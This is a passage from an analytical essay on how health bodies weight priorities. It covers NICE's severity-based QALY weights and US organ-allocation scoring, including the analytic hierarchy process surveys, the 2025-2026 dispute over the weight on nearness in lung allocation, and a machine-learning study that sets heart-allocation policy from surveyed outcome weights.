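
OHE's cut-offs also pose a practical problem, because they would give a typical new medicine nearly the highest weight. In the 91 decisions that NICE reviewed, the average condition took 64% of patients' future health. Weights that apply so widely mainly favour new medicines over the services that lose funding to pay for them, and do little to prioritise severe conditions over other conditions with new medicines. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of the 2022 changes, similarly argues that routine weighting effectively raises the price the health service will pay for some technologies. Some of the patients who lose services may also be severely ill. Their QALYs should then get extra weight too, but NICE can't apply it because it doesn't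 know who those patients are.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The cut-offs and multipliers have stayed the same since 2022, but in April 2026 the normal range for good value rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The government made this decision, and NICE (2025) told its board that new regulations would give the health department power to direct NICE on the threshold.

NICE also changed how it measures quality of life when it adopted a new "value set" on 27 August 2026 (Lamb, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, ABPI, 2026). A value set converts patients' answers about pain, mobility and other problems into a score, using surveys of how bad the public thinks each state of health is. When NICE consulted on the change, it published estimates of how the new scores would have affected 39 past decisions. The cost per QALY would have fallen by a median of 12% for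 cancer medicines and risen by a median of 59% for medicines that improve life without extending it, though the second figure rests on only 11 estimates. Losing a severity weight of 1.7 would raise a medicine's cost per weighted QALY by 70%, which is not much more. Public answers therefore strongly and directly affect how many QALYs a treatment is estimated to produce, but they still influence the severity weights mostly indirectly.

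NICE is now trying to find out what weights the public would choose. Between July and September 2025, 30 people took part in four workshops. Many accepted from the start that gains in severe conditions should count for more, according to NICE's report on the workshops, but they found the cut-offs and multipliers arbitrary. Some asked why there wasn't a sliding scale. Under the present rule, a group that loses 94% of its future health can get a weight of 1.2, while one that loses 95% gets 1.7. Many participants became more cautious about extra weight once they learned that paying for new treatments takes money from other care. NICE made no immediate change, but recommended a larger survey to test whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 fit public values. The main phase of that survey began in January 2026, and the final report is due by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public*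 (2026).

### Why not count every QALY equally?

The main objection to all such weights is that they depend on the survey method. OHE's respondents gave extra weight to people who would lose most of their future health, while Morrell's respondents avoided choosing people with two years to live. The Dutch respondents wanted no priority for poorer patients, but Meulman and colleagues cite an Australian study in which people valued gains to the poorest fifth five times as much as gains to the richest. NICE accepts that results vary with the method and with how researchers frame the questions. A sceptic could reasonably say that a funding body should count every QALY equally until the surveys agree.

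Defenders of preference weights reply that equal weights are also a value judgement. Equal weights count a year of health the same for someone who would otherwise die at 20 as for someone with a minor illness at 80, and many people reject that. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks equal weights are neutral, but it doesn't show that the weights from any particular survey are better. A funding body that gives some patients a weight of 1.7 when the right figure is 1.2 will sometimes take more health from other patients than it can justify.

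The survey results also conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys covered different questions. OHE asked about shares of future health lost, Morrell and colleagues about features of an illness, and Meulman and colleagues about how to split a total. The conflict over people with little time left is harder to explain this way. NICE cites advice from Keetharuth and colleagues (2024) to use several methods and look for broad agreement instead of one precise number. Broad agreement would be enough for some decisions. In the example of the £1 million budget, it wouldn't matter whether the right weight was 1.5 or 2, since the severely ill would get the treatment either way. If some methods gave 1.2 and others 1.7, a committee would have to make the choice and defend it on grounds other than the surveys.

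## Setting criteria weights by community survey in US organ allocation

Since 2020, OPTN committees in the US have asked patients, transplant professionals and the general public how much each criterion should count, and then chosen the weights for a new allocation policy themselves. NICE, by contrast, set its severity weights before it began asking the public about them.

As in kidney exchange, the argument for surveying the community is that medical training doesn't settle how much each criterion should count. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, a report for the OPTN's heart committee, calls such a choice "values laden rather than a clinical or operational question". The argument for leaving the final decision to a committee is that survey participants are volunteers, not a sample of the public, and may not know how a given weight would affect allocation.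 The committee must also follow federal law, which limits the criteria it can use.

### From weights to a score

The older US rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries between them, such as a circle around the donor hospital. The OPTN's replacement, called continuous distribution, ranks patients by a composite allocation score. For each criterion, a rating scale turns the facts about a patient into a number r between 0 and 1. The score multiplies each rating by the criterion's weight w and adds up the results:

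score = w_1 · r_1 + w_2 · r_2 + …

In the lung policy that took effect in March 2023, the weights add up to 100, with 25 for urgency and 10 for placement efficiency. Patients near the donor hospital get points for placement efficiency because shorter trips are cheaper and simpler to arrange.

Suppose two adults differ only on these two criteria. The first is more urgent, rated 0.64 against 0.40, and gains 0.24 × 25 = 6 points on the second. The second is nearer, rated 0.8 against 0.3, and gains back 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. The first ranks higher by one point.

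### The analytic hierarchy process

The committees surveyed the community with the analytic hierarchy process, which Saaty set out in a 1980 book. It converts judgements of how much more important one criterion is than another into a set of weights. Participants compare every pair of criteria, so six criteria require 15 comparisons. For each pair, they choose the more important criterion and rate the difference from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for extreme importance. An analyst enters the answers in a grid, where each cell shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's. The cell for the reverse comparison holds the reciprocal.

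Suppose someone judges urgency to be twice as important as being a child, being a child twice as important as being nearby, and urgency four times as important as being nearby. These answers are consistent because two times two is four. Only weights in the ratio 4:2:1 match all three answers. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

If the person answers 9 to the last question instead of 4, no weights can match all three answers. The standard method then uses the grid's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the grid. With three criteria, the analyst can get the same weights by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each cube root by the sum of all three.

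| | Urgency | Child | Nearby | Row product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 2.62 | 0.65 |
| Child | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Nearby | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/18 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Urgency now counts 6.9 times as much as being nearby, a compromise between the 9 the person stated and the 4 their other answers imply. The new answer also makes urgency count 2.6 times as much as being a child, although the person still says it should count twice as much.

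The analyst also calculates how inconsistent the answers are. Multiplying the grid by the weights enlarges them by a factor called the eigenvalue, which equals the number of criteria if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger if they aren't. Here the eigenvalue is 3.074 for three criteria, so the consistency index is (3.074 − 3) / (3 − 1), or 0.037. Grids of this size filled in at random have an average index of about 0.58, and dividing 0.037 by 0.58 gives a consistency ratio of about 0.06. Analysts conventionally accept ratios up to 0.10, so they would accept this person's answers, even though one answer is more than double what the other two imply.

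Some inconsistency comes from the scale, which stops at 9. Someone who thinks one criterion is five times as important as a second, and the second five times as important as a third, would have to answer 25 when comparing the first with the third to be consistent.

### Why a weight depends on its rating scale

Participants judge how important urgency or nearness is in general, but a weight in the score is only the number of points separating a patient rated 0 on a criterion from a patient rated 1. Its effect therefore depends on which patients the designers place at each end of the scale.

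The OPTN's analysis of the weights implicit in its older lung policy put distance at 81% of the total. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) explains that this figure came from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant to be feasible. When the comparison used less extreme distances, this weight was still the largest but far below 81%.

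This effect can be calculated under the simplifying assumption that points fall evenly with distance. If the scale ended at 1,000 nautical miles instead of 4,415, the designers would have to cut the points for distance from 81 to about 18 to keep the same number of points per mile. With the other criteria still worth 19 points in total, distance would have 49% of the total weight, yet every patient within 1,000 miles would have exactly the same rank as before. The percentage weight on distance therefore means little without the range of distances it covers.

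The kidney survey opened on 27 January, according to *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022). Four days later, while people were still answering, the OPTN reworded the description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other patient was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. The correction was sensible, but people who answered before it may have had a different distance in mind than people who answered after it.

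The lung survey had a similar problem with survival. Participants compared urgency with the chance of surviving at least one year after a transplant, and some commented that one year was too short. The policy, however, scores expected survival over five years, and the participants' answers don't show what weight they would have given to five-year survival.

### What the surveys found

The lung survey had 196 participants, who took eight minutes on average. Hospital professionals made up 44% and patients 31%. To stop the professionals' views from dominating, Alcorn also calculated weights that count six groups equally. The drawback is that the four smaller groups got two-thirds of the influence, though they made up only a quarter of the participants. One of those groups, staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors, ranked past living donors first, while all the other groups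 ranked them last or second to last.

The table compares the equal-group results with the weights in the lung policy, before and after the change described below.

| Criterion | Community survey, 2020 | Policy until May 2026 | Policy since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
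| Under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past living donor | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The final policy gave past donors less than half the weight the community gave them, and it gave urgency and survival more weight than the community did. The lung committee had also done the exercise and put 27% on urgency, so the policy's weight for urgency was closer to the committee's than to the community's. Placement efficiency kept the community's weight of 10% until 2026.

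Of the kidney survey's 431 participants, 65% were hospital professionals, 10% were patients, and only 1% were members of the general public or others. Urgency, defined as having no way to get dialysis, ranked first and nearness ranked last. Larkin warns the committee that this was "not a public opinion survey" and advises it to read the comments alongside the ratings. Some comments show that the criteria overlap. One participant objected to comparing a child with an adult expected to keep a kidney for a long time, because a child would normally be expected to live longer anyway.

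The heart survey was the largest of the three, with 702 responses. After adjusting for the mix of participants, Messick reports weights of 37.4% for medical urgency, 23.7% for children and 14.1% for past living donors. The remaining weights were 10% to 12% for being hard to match, depending on the group, about 6% for good results after transplant, about 5% for a long wait and about 3% for nearness. Patients and carers, the general public, hospital professionals, organ recovery staff and laboratory staff all ranked the seven criteria in the same order and gave them similar weights. The liver survey had found more disagreement between patients and professionals.

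Such agreement is good evidence for the order of the criteria, but their exact weights are less certain. In the hospital professionals' results, urgency counts nearly 13 times as much as nearness. Nobody could have given that ratio directly on the 1-to-9 scale of the lung and kidney surveys, so it must come partly from how the method combines answers about other pairs.

Some of the survey results differed from what the heart committee had expected. Members had thought that waiting time and outcomes after transplant would rank in the middle or higher. They accepted the low weight on outcomes because it agreed with public comments and because they didn't expect to include that criterion in the first version of the policy. They had also expected a lower weight for past donors, and attributed the higher one to the many patients and carers who took part, who would want to encourage donation. The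 survey results don't support this explanation, because patients and carers gave past donors 13.8%, the same as hospital professionals and less than the general public's 14.9%.

The committee worried most about nearness. Members said it might need a higher weight if the policy was to make allocation more efficient, and they asked for more comments, especially from hospital professionals and organ recovery staff. But these groups, who would have to transport the hearts, had already given nearness weights of 2.9% and 2.8%. It was reasonable for the committee to ask why. If members had simply raised the weight, the purpose of the survey would have been unclear, since they had readily accepted the results they expected.

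### Judging weights by their effects

In 2021, the economist Alvin Roth recorded on his blog the more basic objection that the method ignores how the weights affect outcomes and incentives. Someone can say that nearness matters little without knowing whether giving it more weight would lead to more deaths or fewer. And if urgency earns many points, a hospital may have less reason to transplant patients before they become very ill.

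The OPTN replies that the survey is only one input. Messick describes two further steps for heart allocation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would use machine learning with policy simulations to search for weights that improve chosen outcomes, and the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, would simulate the resulting policies. The committee could then see the likely effects of a set of weights and adjust it.

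The lung committee did something similar in October 2025 to help patients with blood type O. All blood types had been getting transplants faster since the 2023 policy, but type O patients had gained least. According to the OPTN (2025) meeting summary, analysts varied the weight on blood type from 0% to 50%, adjusted the other weights in proportion, and averaged 15 simulations for each policy. A higher weight narrowed the gap in transplant rates but didn't close it, while total deaths on the waiting list and travel distance stayed about the same. Changing the rating scale as well could narrow the gap further, but changing the scale alone had little effect. When the analysts kept the weight at its existing 5% and optimised the scale for transplant rates, type A patients lost all their points and type O patients gained only slightly.

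This answers part of the objection, since nobody could have learned these things from a survey. But the simulations don't remove the need for value judgements. One member asked which weight would do most to equalise the share of patients who get a transplant, the transplant rate and the time to transplant together. The presenter replied that they could consider how to combine the three measures. Someone would then have to decide how much each measure should count, which means setting weights again, this time for outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues propose surveying people about outcomes from the start.

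Simulations also handle incentives and other changes in behaviour poorly. The model's training data didn't distinguish organs that went to patients in order of their scores from those that didn't, so the model couldn't predict what would happen if people began to follow the policy more or less closely. This became the main issue in the dispute over lungs.

### The dispute over nearness

The 2023 lung policy seems to have achieved much of what it was meant to do. In *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, Krynychka and Hartwig (2026) reviewed early studies and found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Hartwig chaired the lung committee, so he isn't neutral, but the OPTN's data also showed significantly lower death rates for patients with blood types O and B.

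The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, was concerned about organs allocated out of sequence. This happens when an organ goes to someone outside the order the policy produces, often because the people placing it are running out of time. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. If that happens often enough, the weights in the policy no longer decide who gets an organ. For example, 87% of lungs from type O donors went to type O patients when placed in sequence, compared with 78% when placed out of sequence.

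HRSA wanted a higher weight on placement efficiency. On 17 November 2025, twelve members of the lung committee voted to keep the current weight and monitor the situation, and none voted for a change. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if they had to. Nine members chose a weight of 15% with a steeper rating scale for distance, and three abstained (OPTN, 2025). Three days later, the OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase to 15% (OPTN, 2025, board meeting summary). The change took effect in May 2026.

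HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes it as an increase from 10% to 15%, with a proportional cut in everything else. That understates the effect on the ranking, which depends on how placement efficiency trades against the other criteria. Before the change, its weight was 10/25 = 0.40 of the weight on urgency. It is now 15/23.61 = 0.635 of it, an increase of 59%. The increase is the same against every other criterion, because all of them shrank from a total of 90 points to 85 in proportion:

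(15 / 10) ÷ (85 / 90) ≈ 1.59

In the earlier example, the more urgent patient led by one point. With the new weights and the same ratings, that patient's advantage from urgency falls from 6 points to 5.7, and the other patient's advantage from being nearer rises from 5 to 7.5. The nearer patient now leads by 1.8 points. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution but commented in a personal capacity, argued that the proportional cut was unlikely to matter much because the other criteria keep the same relative weights. This is true only when patients are equally near.

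The 59% applies to equal differences in rating, but HRSA also replaced the two old distance scales with a single new one, so the same two hospitals may now differ more or less in rating than before. The effect per mile could therefore be larger or smaller than 59%, depending on the distances.

HRSA argued that out-of-sequence allocation had risen when the 2023 policy began, especially in regions such as the Northeast and Midwest, where the policy had made travel and logistics harder. In the West, where allocation had changed little, compliance hadn't fallen in the same way. HRSA said that, across all organs, the practice affected one in five organs in a year and about 90% of patients on the waiting list, and that it exposed the OPTN to lawsuits, which used up money that could have helped patients. HRSA's representative described the predicted increase in deaths as small and partly speculative,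 and said that about two months of data would show whether the change was working. Sinha added that if urgency counts for less relative to nearness, hospitals may have less reason to let patients become extremely ill before a transplant, and more patients might survive in the long run.

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient charity, objected that the board had overruled a unanimous committee and skipped the public comment that usually precedes a major change. It campaigned with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation and 17 other patient groups to have the policy reconsidered. The society argued that the board lacked good evidence that the problem existed or that the remedy would work. It warned that patients far from donors could lose access, as could those with type O blood or many antibodies, who already have fewer suitable donors. Directors of lung programmes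 in California and Washington made similar objections and asked the OPTN to suspend the change. Patricia Wagner, who had a double lung transplant in 1999 at a hospital at least four hours' drive from her home, feared that people in her position would face longer and more harmful waits.

HRSA wanted more weight on nearness to get hospitals and organ recovery organisations to follow the policy. It didn't claim that a patient deserves a lung for living near the donor, and few people would think so. Survey participants had no way to judge whether the extra weight would get the policy followed, so the community's low weight on nearness doesn't show that HRSA was wrong.

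HRSA therefore needed evidence that shorter distances would improve compliance, but the evidence was weak. In simulations, the committee's fallback option cut the median travel distance by about 100 nautical miles but reduced the number of hospitals among the first 25 offers only from 16 to 14. One member pointed out that the time limits for answering offers would allow the first 20 patients to take at least 11 hours, however near the hospitals were. Another organisation's representative gave reasons other than distance for the five lungs it had placed out of sequence that year. In four cases the donor's family or hospital had set a deadline, and in the fifth there was a late refusal. Out-of-sequence allocation had also begun to fall before the change, though board members wondered whether this would last once the extra attention ended.

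The evidence of harm was uncertain too. Simulated deaths rose slightly at 15%, but within the margin of error, and rose more clearly above 15%. Short patients, many of them women, seemed likely to lose some access. A representative of the Registry warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a modest effect to show up quickly, and that patients who wait longer may survive to transplant but arrive in worse condition. Two months of data could therefore show whether lungs were travelling shorter distances, but probably not whether more patients were dying. The board's power to reverse the policy is less reassuring if the monitoring period is too short to detect the main harm.

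The dispute also changed who made the final decision. In 2021, the committee that ran the survey could use the results as it saw fit, but in 2025 its advice affected only the choice among options it didn't want. The OPTN (2026) summary of an executive committee meeting describes the board's vote as a response to a directive from HRSA.

### What has happened since

The public comment period ended on 3 July 2026. The OPTN (2026) agenda for the board's meeting on 16 July had no item on lungs in the open session, and HRSA announced no decision in its *August 2026 update* (2026). At that point the 15% weight was still temporary, and the board was due to meet again on 28 and 29 September. Under the board's resolution, the change expires in May 2027, twelve months after it took effect, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

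HRSA has also paused work on extending continuous distribution to other organs. Many board members objected when they discussed the pause in July 2025, and one asked why HRSA had told the new board about it instead of asking. HRSA replied that the length of the pause would depend on progress, not a set date, according to the OPTN (2025) summary. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), published in January, stated that the pause would last until the OPTN finished correcting out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA did not announce an end to the pause in its *May 2026 update* (2026) or its August update. Until the pause ends, hearts stay under the older system of classes, and the weights from the 702 survey responses have no effect on who gets a heart.

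## Asking people about policy outcomes

The dispute over lungs was about the effects of giving nearness more weight, which survey participants had no way to judge. Researchers could instead ask people which results they want from an allocation policy, such as fewer deaths, and then use a computer to calculate how much weight nearness should get.

### Ends and means

In *FutureMatch* (Dickerson and Sandholm, 2015), a system for kidney exchange, experts choose a goal, such as maximizing the total time that transplanted kidneys last. The system learns how good each possible match would be from data on US transplants since 1987, and it learns which patients and donors to match now and which to keep for later. Dickerson and Sandholm had run the computing for a large exchange, and in their experience people are bad at working out how to achieve a goal.

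*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best use of one heart depends on the next donor. A type O heart arrives that suits both a type AB patient and a type O patient, and the AB patient would gain slightly more from it. The next heart is type A, which only the AB patient can use. If the AB patient gets the first heart, the second is wasted and the total gain is 10. If the O patient gets the first and the AB patient the second, the total is 19. A survey respondent who gave the first heart to the AB patient might have good values but not know about the next donor.

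*FutureMatch* also gives a sense of how much the method of pursuing a goal matters. Even when its goal included more equity between patients, it was more efficient than ordinary matching that aimed only at efficiency but ignored the future.

Experts set the goal in *FutureMatch*, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues used a survey to set it in a study of heart transplants. They object to asking which patient should come first, as Freedman and colleagues did, or which criterion matters more, as the OPTN did, because this leaves the public to design the means of reaching the goal. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, a position paper by the same team, adds that the criteria are often correlated in real patients, so people can't sensibly compare two of them with all else equal. It also questions the large weight that the OPTN's heart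 survey gave to past living donors. It argues that the weight should be zero for a fixed group of patients, but that a positive weight makes sense as a way to encourage more people to donate.

This last example shows that people can disagree about what counts as an end. Someone may think past donors have earned priority, whether or not giving it to them attracts new donors. A survey that covers only results such as survival leaves out that view.

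### One formula for a whole policy

Zilberstein and colleagues consulted clinical experts and settled on six system outcomes:

- the average number of life years that a donor heart adds
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive their first year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the share of patients from economically distressed communities who get a heart
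- the share of hard-to-match patients, meaning those with type O blood or many antibodies, who get a heart
- the average distance that a heart travels

They rescale each outcome to run from 0 to 1 over a fixed range and assume that a person values a policy by a weighted sum:

value = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2 + … + w_6 · x_6

Here x is a rescaled outcome, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The formula looks like a composite allocation score, but it scores a whole policy instead of a patient.

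If researchers know only that a person never objects to an improvement in any outcome, a survey might need an enormous number of questions. Consider the policies that score equally well on exactly half of the outcomes and zero on the rest. There are 20 such policies with six outcomes and 184,756 with twenty. None of them is at least as good as another on every outcome, so a person could accept any selection of them, and researchers learn nothing about the others from an answer about one. To find one that two people both accept, researchers may have to check nearly all of them. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed to find the best policy for two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

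The proof is a good reason to assume some structure, but not necessarily a weighted sum. A formula in which each extra life year counts for less than the one before would also rule out the arbitrary preferences in the proof. And with only six outcomes, exponential growth is less of a problem than it sounds.

### How each answer narrows the weights

Participants see two policies side by side, with all six outcomes in ordinary units, and either choose one or say the two are too close to call. Each choice rules out some possible weights.

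Suppose there are only two outcomes, life years with weight w and waiting-list survival with weight 1 − w, where w could initially be anything from 0 to 1. The computer first offers a choice between policy A, which is 0.3 better on life years, and policy B, which is 0.3 better on survival. A participant who chooses A must have a w above 0.5. The computer then offers a choice between a policy that is 0.1 better on life years and one that is 0.3 better on survival. These would be equally good if w were 0.75, so a participant who prefers the second must have a w below 0.75. Together, the two answers narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.75.

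With six outcomes, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region, and each answer removes the part on one side of a flat cut. The computer finds the analytic centre, a point well inside the remaining region, and builds two policies that would be equally good under the weights at that point. The policies differ in the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. The computer also leaves a small margin at each cut, so that a slightly mistaken answer doesn't exclude a participant's true weights.

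This usually works quickly, but it can stall, and the number of questions it will need can't be known in advance. After 30 questions, Zilberstein and colleagues switch to a method adapted from work by Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), which has a known limit on the expected number of questions. This method searches for the participant's favourite among a huge set of hypothetical policies. In each policy, the squares of the six rescaled outcomes add up to 1, so no policy can score highly on everything. If a person uses a weighted-sum formula, their favourite will be the policy whose outcomes are in the same proportions as their weights, so finding that policy also finds the weights. For example, someone who weights only life years and survival, in the ratio 4 to 3, will prefer a policy that scores 0.8 and 0.6 on them to every other policy in the set.

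The computer starts with millions of these policies, spaced so that at least one is close to any possible set of weights. In each round it draws a small random sample, which the participant sorts through pairwise comparisons. The resulting order implies the answers to many questions the participant is never asked. If the formula is right, someone who would give up three points of survival for one life year would also give up six points for two. By adding up trades like this, the computer can show that many other policies are worse than the best one in the sample, and discard them. Cohen-Addad and colleagues proved that each round removes at least half of the remaining policies on average. The expected number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes, far slower than exponentially. The computer also uses the answers to the first 30 questions to discard more policies.

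The method guarantees that the final weights are within a chosen distance of the true ones, here 0.05, but only if the person has fixed weights and answers without error. The researchers also tested it on simulated participants who misjudged policies by up to 0.1. The error in the weights stayed below 0.35, which is seven times the target, and was 30% smaller than with a rival method that needs about as many questions.

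### What the participants wanted

Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. Each person answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8, and then 10 more to test the result. The table shows their average weights.

| Outcome | Range in the survey | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
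| One-year survival without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance travelled per heart | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

As in the lung policy, the weights mean little without their ranges. Given these ranges, one more life year per heart is worth about 3.9 percentage points of waiting-list survival, or about 540 fewer miles of travel. Participants also disagreed widely. The standard deviation of the weight on hard-to-match patients is larger than the average weight, so a few people must have given this outcome far more weight than most did.

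Participants' own weights correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers to the 10 test questions. The figure is 80% without the answers of "too close to call", which the formula can match only with an exact tie. This is much better than guessing, but one clear preference in five still went against the weights the method had inferred. The errors could come from careless answers or from values that a weighted sum can't express.

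To look for such values, the researchers gave three language models the survey answers and written explanations of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices. The best attempt predicted 79.2% of the test answers correctly, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3% for the same people, a difference of 4 answers out of 130. This result gives no reason to prefer the language models, but it is only weak evidence for the weighted sum, because the models, two of which were small, may have used the explanations poorly.

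The sample is too narrow to generalise from. Fourteen of the 26 participants had doctorates and 15 lived in the US Northeast. Another 22 people quit the survey after an average of 8.3 questions. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is about the number of large heart transplant centres in the US, but the participants didn't represent those centres. A better defence is that the study shows the method works at a manageable length, so a public body could run it with patients, donors' families and hospital staff. That body would need to find out why nearly half the people quit, since those who stay for 40 questions may want different things from those who don't.

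A larger survey would also include people who stand to gain from the result. According to the position paper, small rural hospitals benefit when organs travel further, and urban hospitals benefit when they don't. Staff at either kind of hospital could exaggerate their views about miles travelled as easily as their views about nearness.

Zilberstein and colleagues combine the participants by averaging their weights. This is the same as maximising their average value for a policy if everyone's values are on a common scale, but the choice of scale affects the result. Suppose one person cares only about life years, while another cares equally about life years and survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1 instead, the ratio is about 2.4 to 1. Nobody can tell from survey answers which scale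 is right. Still, averaging is simple and doesn't magnify errors. If each person's weights are within 0.05 of the truth, the average is too. The researchers accept that other ways of aggregating weights could replace averaging.

### Training a policy with hindsight

To find a policy that scores well under the average weights, Zilberstein and colleagues adapted the training method from their earlier heart paper.

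They start with records of the donors and patients in the US system from January to March 2019. Because the whole period is in the past, a computer can find the allocation that would have scored highest with advance knowledge of every donor and every change in the patients' conditions. The problem is an integer program like the one for kidney exchange, except that each heart goes to at most one patient. Standard software can solve a month of allocations in seconds.

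Each donor heart then becomes a training example, made up of the patients who were waiting and the one who got the heart in the hindsight solution. A neural network learns to pick the same patient without seeing the future. For each compatible patient, the policy calculates:

priority = predicted life years gained − correction

The network supplies the correction. In the earlier paper, which maximised life years alone, the correction measured the value of keeping a patient for a later heart. It would lower the priority of the AB patient in the example above, who can use almost any heart. In the newer study, it also adjusts for the other five outcomes. Training changes the network to raise the chosen patient's share of the total score, where each patient's score is the exponential of their priority. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to a whole waiting list.

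The researchers tested the learned policy on the rest of 2019, in a simulation built from the real sequence of donors and patients. They compared it with the existing US policy, with a rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years, and with the best allocation possible in hindsight for the test period.

| Outcome | Existing policy | Life-years rule | Learned policy | Hindsight optimum |
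|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
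| Score under the surveyed weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

### How much the survey added

The learned policy scores 0.133 higher than the existing one. The life-years rule, which uses no survey answers, scores 0.122 higher, so about 92% of the improvement was available without a survey. Most of the improvement comes from life years, which more than double under both. The earlier heart paper found a similar pattern when it trained policies for life years alone. In that simulation, the existing policy gained 1,422 life years a month, the life-years rule 3,280 and the best learned policy 3,302, so learning to plan ahead added only 22.

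The survey's effect is the difference between the learned policy and the life-years rule. Under the learned policy, the transplant rate is 5.4 points higher for patients from distressed communities and 3.3 points higher for hard-to-match patients, but each heart yields 0.11 fewer life years. Applied to the yearly totals that participants saw, this would mean about 54 more transplants for the first group and 83 for the second (some patients may be in both), and about 380 fewer life years. Many people would accept that trade, though not someone who cared only about life years.

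The learned policy and the life-years rule differ by only 0.011 in total score, which makes this trade look small. When the researchers tested the participants' weights, they also reported accuracy with a tolerance of 0.1, which raised it from 75.8% to 91.2%. That tolerance is about nine times the difference between the two policies, so weights can pass the looser test without being precise enough to show which policy a participant would prefer.

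Participants gave their second-largest weight to survival on the waiting list, but it hardly affected the results. In one of the survey's comparisons, survival was 53.5% under one policy and 67.4% under the other, a difference of 692 deaths a year. In the simulation, it was between 87.3% and 87.6% under every policy. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately let the survey include results that no current policy could produce, so that the weights would still be usable if medicine or the supply of donors changed. The disadvantage is that participants had to weigh large trade-offs that never arose in the optimisation.

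All the scores in the table use the surveyed weights, so the figure of 0.95 shows that the optimiser worked but doesn't show that the goal was right. The ratios also depend on where each scale starts. The survival scale runs from 50% to 100%, so every policy gets about 0.21 for a survival rate of about 87%. If the scale had started at 80%, with the same value for each percentage point, the existing policy would have 0.47 of the hindsight score, the life-years rule 0.88 and the learned policy 0.92. The differences between the policies' scores would stay the same.

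The individual outcomes are stronger evidence for the learned policy than the ratios are. The learned policy does at least slightly better than the existing one on every outcome except distance. If the simulation is right, anyone who doesn't put much weight on distance should prefer the learned policy, whatever their other weights.

The simulation is open to doubt, especially for life years. It relies on statistical predictions of how long each patient would live with and without a given heart, and the same kind of prediction both guides the learned policy and measures its success. Selecting patients with the largest predicted gains tends to favor those whose gains the model has overestimated, so the true figure is probably below 10 years. The existing policy doesn't use these predictions and has less of this bias, so the gap between the two policies is probably smaller than it looks.

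The earlier heart paper also assumed that hospitals accept every offer, but according to the position paper, they accept fewer than 1% of heart offers. The position paper acknowledges that some refusals may correct bad priorities in the existing policy. If so, a simulation without refusals would make the current system look worse than it is. Hospitals also adapt to new rules. After a change in 2018 gave higher priority to patients with a certain kind of heart pump, the share of patients with that pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. A simulation that replays old records can't predict such a response.

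Still, nobody can responsibly try a new policy on patients without simulating it first, and the OPTN's committees rely on simulations too. Zilberstein and colleagues note that better survival predictions could replace the present ones without changing the rest of the method. The position paper recommends relying less on facts that hospitals can manipulate and checking some cases at random. These measures would help reduce gaming, but a public body would still need to monitor the policy's effects after it began.

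### How outcomes hide individual patients

A participant who compares two policies by their outcomes never sees which patients each policy passes over. For example, none of the six outcomes mentions age, but a policy that maximises life years will tend to favour younger patients. Someone could choose more life years in every question and be dismayed to learn this.

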